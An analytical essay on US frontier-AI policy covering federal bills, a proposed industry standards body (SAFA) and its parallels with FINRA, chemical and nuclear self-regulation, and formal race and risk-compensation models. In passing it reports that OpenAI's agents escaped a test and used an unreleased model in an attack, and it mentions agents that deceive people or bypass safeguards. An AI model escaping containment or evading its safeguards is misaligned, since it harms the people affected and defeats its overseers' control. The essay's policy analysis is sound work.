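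All three sponsors now want federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed. In July, the FRONTIER Act would still have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts or regulators would still have to decide which laws qualify, and a state law may be stricter on audits but looser on incident reports.

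The bills' prospects improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump remains the main obstacle. He can veto a bill, and in September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so if every Democrat voted in favour, about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

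### Whether the rules would arrive too late

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Amodei's warning about a botnet that could seize the internet covered the period up to September 2027. If he were right about the timing, the power that would matter most is the Commerce Secretary's power to order an emergency halt, which would begin almost at once.

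A bill can also be out of date when it is introduced. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it.

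Supporters reply that Congress should set the duty and leave the technical details to people who can change them quickly. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers competing verifiers whom the government holds accountable for results. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by giving a new under secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Those rules would be easier to amend than a statute.

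This answers the objection for tests and safeguards, which an agency can update, but it works less well for who is covered. The July bill allows the under secretary to raise the computing and spending thresholds but makes no provision for lowering them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models will fall below the thresholds, and Congress will have to act again to cover them.

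The speed of AI development is also an argument against leaving AI law to Congress alone. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year federal block on state AI rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If federal law set only a minimum, states could respond to new risks while Congress debates.

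One argument against waiting is that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Nat Purser, whose organisation AVERI supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, made this point in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An inspector who starts work in 2027 would at least have some experience by the time models are even harder to understand.

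### Whether the largest companies would benefit

Lawyers, audits and reports cost a small company a larger share of its income than a big one. The companies asking for rules are also big and have a position to defend. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held". But he also thinks developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals while they are seeking money from public investors.

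Trump makes nearly the opposite complaint. He has asked when the leaders of an industry ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Either fear could be right, depending on what a law requires. A requirement to file long documents favours companies with large legal departments, while a limit on how fast capabilities may grow most restricts the company that is ahead.

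The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers reasonably address the worry about small firms. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has none of the bill's developer duties unless it trains a frontier model itself. A newcomer that does train one must publish a report and disclose critical incidents, but it needs no annual audit until it reaches both the revenue and the spending thresholds. The tiers also leave a gap, because a cheaply trained model can be as dangerous as an expensive one.

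Small firms may have more to fear from 50 different state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned that inconsistent state rules are especially hard on smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave certain states. The sponsors' federal minimum would do little to address his concern, because companies would still have to track every state with stricter rules.

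### Developers outside the rules

If American developers slow down and Chinese ones carry on, US law may change who leads without making AI safer. This problem, called leakage, is worse with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A September estimate by Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware, put open-weight models, many of them Chinese, just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. An American pause of more than four months could therefore put developers outside the rules in the lead if they kept up their pace. They might slow down, however, because some of them learn from the outputs of American models and would have less to copy.

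The text of the FRONTIER Act covers some foreign companies, because it applies to any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a frontier model. US officials could fine a Chinese firm with American customers and assets, but they would have little power over a firm with neither. An emergency order also could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

One reply is that China has reasons to impose its own limits. In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued that Beijing could tolerate open release because Chinese models were not yet dangerous. It said that releasing models with advanced hacking skills would threaten China's own computers too. Reuters had reported that the government was already considering restrictions on the most capable models, possibly including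 on open release. The article predicted that Chinese models would have advanced hacking skills within about six months, so early 2027 should provide a test of the argument.

Another reply is that the United States can slow China by other means. Amodei would combine pacing at home with tighter export controls on advanced chips, and he believes the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The two policies are partly complementary, since each month export controls add to the lead is a month American developers could spend on safety. But this reply is weaker if the lead really is about four months, and Chinese officials may be less willing to negotiate limits with a government that is trying to hold their industry back.

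In September the White House announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, called for a secure channel for such emergencies, modelled on the Soviet-era "red phone", according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

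Incident reporting does not limit what a developer may train, how quickly it may advance or whether it may publish a model for anyone to download. A hotline also gives neither country a right to inspect the other's data centres. The coordination in Amodei's third step would need inspections or some other reliable check, because each government would have the same reason to cheat that companies have at home, and no legislature has authority over both governments.

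## The case for rules set by the industry itself

A self-regulatory organisation is a body run by an industry that writes rules for its members and checks that they follow them. Such a body would require more of AI developers than the Frontier Model Forum, which passes information between its members and leaves each to decide what to do with it. A self-regulatory organisation could also replace an outdated test within weeks, without waiting for Congress.

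The argument rests largely on expertise. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which Congress in practice does not let civil servants earn. A technical staff of 100 would then cost about $100 million a year, a small sum for companies that spend tens of billions on data centres. The government's own testing office has struggled to keep a leader, let alone engineers. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

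### Hassabis's proposal

The best-known version of the idea is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published on 14 July 2026. It proposes a US standards body with federal oversight, funding mostly from the industry, and a board that includes independent experts and people from the open-source community. The body would set benchmarks, and any company whose model reached them would count as a frontier lab, whatever its country. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

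Frontier labs would at first hand over their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for hacking skill and biological threats, and for signs that an agent was deceiving people or trying to bypass its safeguards. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the labs, so that they could not train models to pass. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary.

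Hassabis's proposal is weakest on the move from voluntary to compulsory testing. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs the safety research organisation LawZero, accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Hassabis gives no date and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, so a company that expected to fail could argue every year that the tests were not ready.

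Google's more cautious plan, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), was published a month earlier. It proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" under a federal agency that could veto its rules. The organisation would begin with annual "procedural" audits, which check whether a company has followed its own published safety framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily. Audits against common standards would come later. Auditors would send their final reports to the organisation in confidence, after the company had a chance to respond to the findings. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and keep security flaws from attackers, but customers would not know whether a company's report was good or bad.

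### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Trump administration at first seemed likely to take part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US financial markets, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

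The government's version then stalled. White House staff had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI regulation, and the draft did not get enough support inside the administration. Officials told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The fullest public account is a Chinese-language summary by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relies on anonymously sourced reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

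The three companies were already talking when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. They have provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and plan to have it do four things:

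- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

Clarifying earlier commitments could matter more than it sounds, because many of them are vague. Certifying auditors would fill a gap in the White House accord, but if SAFA opens in 2027, the accord's signatories should already have hired their auditors by then.

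The companies have not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Some members of the working group think CAISI has too few resources for the job and want to add to its tests, but nobody has worked out how to divide the work. Membership is also undecided. The planners do not expect Meta or many developers of open models to face evaluation in the first round, though a model that later reached SAFA's threshold might. Without Meta, SAFA would leave out a company that has the money to compete at the frontier and has already rejected industry-wide coordination.

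The firmest evidence shows only that SAFA is planned, though some accounts describe it as if it already existed. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, and The Information reported that the three hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In September the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and had not contacted some of them.

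### What SAFA would lack

SAFA's planners modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers. FINRA writes rules that have the force of law for its members, examines their conduct, and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm that trades securities for the public must generally belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts it out of that business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can add to or delete them. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Twelve of the governors on FINRA's board represent the public and ten represent the industry.

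Membership in SAFA would be voluntary, and no federal agency would supervise it. Its enforcement powers were still undefined when Stan (2026) summarised the plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. SAFA could fine its members if they signed a contract allowing it to, and a court could enforce that contract. But a company that faced a serious penalty might resign and keep selling the same models. If SAFA became too lenient, no government official could rewrite its rules.

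FINRA has these powers, and critics still find it lenient. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, though SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG has some interest in finding bad brokers because it advises firms that litigate over securities. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he ran FINRA's enforcement. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) concludes from the example of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

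### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself through the Responsible Care programme, which Canadian companies began in 1985 after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In its early years, the programme did not require outside checks on whether they did, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

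*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. It used the toxic emissions data that US plants must report to the government. For each company, it tracked how emissions changed relative to the usual level for plants of the same size and type. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly.

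In a later paper, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger followed plants up to 2001 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of some 69 percent. Companies chose whether to join, so both estimates depend on how well the researchers corrected for differences between members and non-members.

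The two findings are consistent if members kept the promises that served their own interests. An explosion wrecks the company's plant and makes the news, while extra emissions do the company very little harm. AI developers have similar incentives, and so have more reason to follow a code on containing their agents than one on flaws that nobody outside would notice.

In the mid-2000s the US association began requiring outside certification of each member's management system. Fewer studies cover the years since, and they don't show as clearly whether certification helped. Certifiers check that a company has procedures for managing its pollution, but a company with good procedures can still have high emissions. Google's procedural audits would have the same limitation.

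### The nuclear operators

The nuclear industry offers a more encouraging example. US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other operators inspects each plant, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face other executives whose reputations depend on how that plant is run.

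Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The insurer that covers their own plants requires them to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to help pay for a serious accident at any other operator's reactor, with a maximum of more than $150 million for each reactor it runs. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because of this kind of dependence. After Three Mile Island, the operators believed that one more bad accident anywhere could shut them all down.

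Rees also shows that INPO's peer pressure sometimes depended on the government's power to close plants. INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner changed little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

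US reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 88 percent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. This mainly measures reliability, though plants that keep breaking down are often less safe too. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the regulator tightened its rules over the same period and some of the worst plants closed. Neither INPO's peer reviews nor federal inspectors caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick.

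### When self-regulation works

| | FINRA | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Condition of joining the trade association | All operators; the insurer requires it | Undecided |
| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | The companies themselves | INPO staff and rival operators' engineers | Certified auditors; SAFA's own role undecided |
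| Cost of failing | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Expulsion in theory | Shame before peers, dearer insurance | None described |
| Government backing | SEC controls the rules | None for the codes | Regulator can shut a plant | None |

The cases suggest that members must lose something if they fail an inspection or leave. FINRA can take away a broker's business, and an operator that left INPO would have trouble with its insurer, but a chemical company could neglect the Responsible Care codes and lose almost nothing. Inspectors also need to see inside the company and know what good practice looks like, which is much easier for a reactor than for an AI model. Companies find the industry's own inspectors harder to ignore when a regulator stands behind them.

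INPO also benefited from limited competition among its members. In its early years, most US electricity companies sold power in their own territories, so an operator could help a distant plant without losing customers to it. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers. If one company's engineers inspected the other, they would learn highly valuable commercial information, which is probably why SAFA's plans rely on independent auditors.

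AI developers have some of the nuclear operators' fear of one another's mistakes. After a serious disaster caused by one company's model, Congress would be unlikely to restrict only that company. But a developer that is ahead of its competitors may expect to gain more from the next few months than it would lose from a disaster that might never happen. A law that made all frontier developers pay for part of the damage caused by any of them would give each a stronger reason to inspect the others.

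### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he agreed that AI needs guardrails but asked who would draft them, which companies would have a say and who would benefit. Cohere competes with the labs he criticised, but his questions are fair. Three companies that write the tests could choose ones that their own models already pass and that would be expensive for a newcomer.

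As long as SAFA is voluntary, it has limited power to shut companies out, because a start-up that ignored it would break no law. Its certificate could become a barrier if large customers or government buyers began to require it, and a greater one if Congress made it compulsory. These requirements would make SAFA more effective, but also more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

The evidence from finance and chemicals points at least as much to the opposite danger, that rules will be too lenient on the companies that write them. Thomas replies that members want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule burdens some companies more than others and so some member will always gain from enforcing it. This argument is less convincing for a body with three founders, each of which knows that it will be scrutinised in turn.

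An industry body can also favour its founders by leaving subjects out of its remit. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google's plan helps to define what counts as an AI problem. Google would have its new organisation cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would leave everyday uses of AI mostly to existing law. That division is defensible, since a chatbot that gives bad advice needs a different kind of inspector from one that helps with a pathogen. But it is better for a legislature to draw the line than for a company with a stake in where it falls.

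Thomas would deal with capture mainly through the body's design. Independent governors would outnumber industry ones by two or three, and the developers would elect the industry governors together instead of each having a seat. A candidate for the board would need a majority of both groups. If the body failed to write a rule the supervising agency had asked for, the agency could impose its own. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold money.

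Thomas's most important safeguard is that the government supervisor decides who counts as a frontier developer, because incumbents would draw the boundary to suit themselves. Hassabis gives that decision to the standards body, and SAFA's planners would also have SAFA decide which models need evaluation. Hassabis's version at least has a federal overseer who could object. Under SAFA, three companies would decide which of their competitors to examine, and a developer they left out could not appeal to anyone.

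Most of these safeguards need an act of Congress, but Thomas suggests two steps that a president could take sooner. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national security and would protect the developers from antitrust liability. Once CAISI had approved the agreed standards, federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that met them. A developer that left the agreement would lose its government customers, which is a much smaller loss than a broker suffers when FINRA expels it, and Meta could probably afford it.

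## Whether shared safety technology lowers risk or buys speed

Sharing safety methods needs much less enforcement than a promise to slow down. If it lowered risk by as much, there would be little reason to argue over binding rules. Its effect on risk depends on risk compensation, which is how much of the safety gain companies give up by going faster.

### A two-company example

Suppose two equal companies, A and B, each decide whether to test new models carefully or rush them out. They also decide whether to share a method for keeping hackers out. The table gives illustrative figures for their expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

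| | Testing carefully | Sharing the security method |
|---|---|---|
| Both do it | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Only A does it | 1, 8 | 3.5, 4.5 |
| Only B does it | 8, 1 | 4.5, 3.5 |
| Neither does it | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If company B tests carefully, company A earns 6 by doing the same and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 1 by being careful and 3 by rushing. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B, so both rush and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 6 each by testing carefully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 2 for rushing would make careful testing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did.

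Sharing lowers A's payoff by 0.5 through staff time and lost advantage, but raises it by 1 because B becomes less likely to cause an accident that turns customers and legislators against the whole industry. A gains 0.5 overall whether or not B shares anything in return, so nobody has to police the exchange. The economist Scott Barrett has similarly argued that treaties last when each country gains by keeping them.

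This depends on the method giving B little commercial advantage. If it also made B's product better, so that sharing cost A 2 instead of 0.5, A would lose 1 by sharing and so would not share. B would do the same, though both would earn more if both shared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would have been costly to share for this reason, because it also improves the product.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing, which it sets out in a similar table, and cautions readers to trust only the order of the payoffs. The same caution applies here. If an accident harmed each company enough, rushing would leave a company worse off even against a careful rival.

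### Risk compensation in numbers

The payoff table leaves out what B does once it has the method. Suppose total risk equals the hazard per step times the number of steps, where a step is a large training run or the release of a more capable model. Suppose also, again for illustration, that sharing a safety method halves the hazard per step.

| | Hazard per step | Steps taken | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
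| Before sharing | 2% | 5 | 10% |
| After sharing, some extra speed | 1% | 8 | 8% |
| After sharing, twice the steps | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| After sharing, more than twice the steps | 1% | 12 | 12% |
| After sharing, with a cap | 1% | 5 | 5% |

Multiplying the hazard per step by the number of steps slightly overstates total risk (five steps at 2 percent give 9.6 percent, not 10), but the pattern is the same. A method that halves the hazard lowers total risk as long as companies take fewer than twice as many steps. If a method cuts the hazard by only a tenth, about 11 percent more steps cancel the gain, so competition can easily erase a small improvement.

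The cap preserves the full reduction in risk. Without the shared method, the same cap would leave risk at 10 percent, so the two policies reduce risk more together than either does alone. But a cap also brings back the prisoner's dilemma, because each company would profit from taking a sixth step while its rival stopped at five. Companies that privately agreed on a cap might also break competition law.

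*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes step risk, which comes with each gain in capability, from state risk, which builds up every month that a dangerous model exists. A slower company takes the same steps over more months, so it faces the same step risk and more state risk, unless it uses the extra time to make its models safer.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works through a scenario in which a lab runs a 75 percent risk of catastrophe over 18 months. The lab puts half its computing power into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety and the rest into serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the risk to 51 percent if every capability still arrives on its original date. Customers lose services equal to about two months of the lab's average output. The 75 percent starting risk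 is an assumption. If it is 25 percent instead, the same policy lowers it to 14 percent. The fixed dates serve the same purpose as the cap in the table. A lab that used its new knowledge to finish sooner would reduce its risk by less.

### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem with formal models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

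Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Let *s* be a team's safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Let *e* be how much it prefers winning to losing when there is no disaster, and *μ* be how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding the winner. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*.

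With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and 60 percent for five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result from a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

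The model doesn't include a shared safety method, but Armstrong and colleagues name sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to lower enmity. Sharing might therefore help even when the method does little. This seems more promising for governments than for companies, since OpenAI would still lose revenue if a customer moved to Anthropic, however friendly their safety teams were.

In the model, sharing information about capabilities can raise the risk. If the two teams in the 50 percent example can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that openness can also make a race safer, because rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart. In their model, public information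 is safer than private information unless a small lead almost decides the race. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information about some dangerous capabilities as well as defences, so this disagreement matters for what they should tell one another.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled shared safety methods. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces their work with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before.

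In the model, each company chooses how capable a system to build. A more capable system is more likely to beat its rivals and more likely to cause a disaster. The breakthrough makes a system of any given capability safer, but also lets companies build more capable systems at the same risk. A company that declines to do so loses customers to one that does. Competition can erase the entire safety gain, as in the table's ten-step row.

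The exception is a company that already builds the most capable system it can. It can't respond to a safety gain by moving faster, so the gain always lowers its risk. Shared methods therefore help most with companies that care little about safety. A company that takes some care has been holding back, and it may respond to a small improvement by holding back less. Only a large improvement is certain to help with such a company.

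Total risk can even rise, as in the row with 12 steps, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely because it requires restrictive assumptions about how the race is won. The model also leaves out safety methods that raise the limit on capability. Such methods would let even a reckless company use the added safety to pursue more capability, though probably less than a careful company could.

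Stafford, Trager and Dafoe applied the idea to rival states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They found that when states are not yet using the riskiest version of a technology, risk compensation reduces or reverses the benefit of making that version safer. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidies for safety-conscious developers also do not reliably lower risk unless those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

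*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, proposes a way around the problem. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up one kind of technology. Each side complies because it would lose by breaking the deal, much as countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections partly in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only for some sizes of gap between leader and laggard. Still, the idea suggests that a developer with valuable safety methods should ask for something in return, such as a limit on training, because it loses that leverage if it gives the methods away.

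### Han and colleagues on voluntary commitments

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes the simpler race that The Anh Han's group starts from. In it, safe development costs more and takes longer, but a company that skips precautions may suffer a setback that wipes out its own winnings.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, assume that a company that skips safety precautions moves 1.5 times as fast as one that takes them. If the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, two companies that skip precautions together earn more than two that take them, because the extra speed outweighs the losses. Above 78 percent, skipping precautions loses so much that companies learn to take them without any rules. Between the two figures, they would earn more if both took precautions, but competition pushes both to skip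 them.

These thresholds imply a form of risk compensation. If a shared method cut the chance of a setback from 85 percent to 60 percent, companies would stop choosing care. A tool that made careful testing quicker would encourage care. If it reduced the reckless company's speed advantage from 1.5 to 1.2, companies would choose care once the chance of a setback passed 72 percent instead of 78. Automated testing may therefore be safer to share than a method that only reduces the consequences of skipping tests.

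Han and colleagues then compared two ways of using penalties. Punishing all unsafe development can cause what they call over-regulation, stopping companies from taking low risks that would benefit them as a group. In the alternative, companies may promise one another to develop safely, and only those that break the promise face a penalty, which slows them down. Careful companies refuse to hold back for rivals that will not promise. This approach produced good outcomes at every level of risk, provided that punishment hurt the cheater much more than the punisher. Otherwise, some companies made the promise and broke it.

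This supports contracts with penalties, but not the White House accord, which has no penalties. The finding on over-regulation is weaker because it assumes that each company's recklessness destroys only its own winnings. A company whose agents attack a hospital does not bear all the harm. Counting harm to outsiders shrinks the range in which recklessness is good for everyone, and may eliminate it.

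Researchers have also put people into races like this. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. After the fifth round, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending each round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested three levels of risk. Participants often chose the unsafe option at all three, and more often when they were behind. If a player's position matters more than the size of the risk, a safety gain may not make people much more reckless, but it will not make a losing company more careful either. The players were not executives with investors to answer to, so these results are only weak evidence about real developers.

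### Pacing without a regulator

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each want to stop if the other does, once the danger is high enough. If each can immediately see when the other stops and trusts it to act sensibly, both stop by a definite point. If monitoring is slow or trust is low, both may keep racing until disaster.

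In their next model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh allow companies to speed up and slow down. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that this research can handle. If it goes beyond that level, both companies face a disaster that would end their profits.

In a simple case, the hazard is the same however far the leader goes beyond the safe level, safety advances at half the companies' top speed, and a company's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard rate is below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into either pacing or racing. Above 1, pacing is stable but racing regardless of circumstances no longer is.

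A safety gain can lead these companies either to pace or to race. At a hazard of 0.9, they could pace indefinitely without any risk. If a shared tool halved the hazard to 0.45, they would stop pacing, because each company would have less to fear from racing ahead. But if sharing also sped up safety research from half of top speed to nine-tenths, the two thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing would then be stable even at 0.45, because a company could stay safe while advancing at nearly top speed.

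A list of jailbreaks mostly lowers the hazard from existing models. Better alignment methods or automated safety research could keep raising the level of capability that is safe, but they are closer to companies' trade secrets.

In many of these cases, each company paces itself because it expects the other to race forever if it cheats, so the threat of a race takes the place of a fine. The threat is weaker when a company can hide a powerful internal model until release, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay in responding is short. Embedded evaluators who reported quickly to the other side could therefore help sustain restraint, even without the power to punish.

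*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, companies race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because a company that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway gains nothing by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company's restraint can change what its rival does. Whether restraint would have this effect among AI developers depends partly on how many there are. Both models mainly analyse two companies, and a third that refused to pace could undo the bargain.

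### Nuclear weapons

Countries have shared safety technology with nuclear-armed rivals. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) examines why the United States helped some nuclear powers protect their weapons and withheld help from others, using the cases of the Soviet Union, post-Soviet Russia, China and Pakistan.

In the early 1960s, US officials openly described permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from detonating without a code, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons scientists worked together for years on protecting warheads and nuclear material. Similar work with Chinese laboratories began in the 1990s but broke down within a few years, amid accusations that China had stolen warhead designs. After 2001, the United States paid for security equipment and training in Pakistan but did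 not share its locks.

Ding's explanation rests largely on the technology's complexity. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complex system takes long contact between engineers. Each meeting may reveal how the weapons work, so the governments need much more trust in each other. The same difference applies to AI. A developer can email a rival a jailbreak, but teaching that rival to train a well-behaved model might mean explaining most of the training process.

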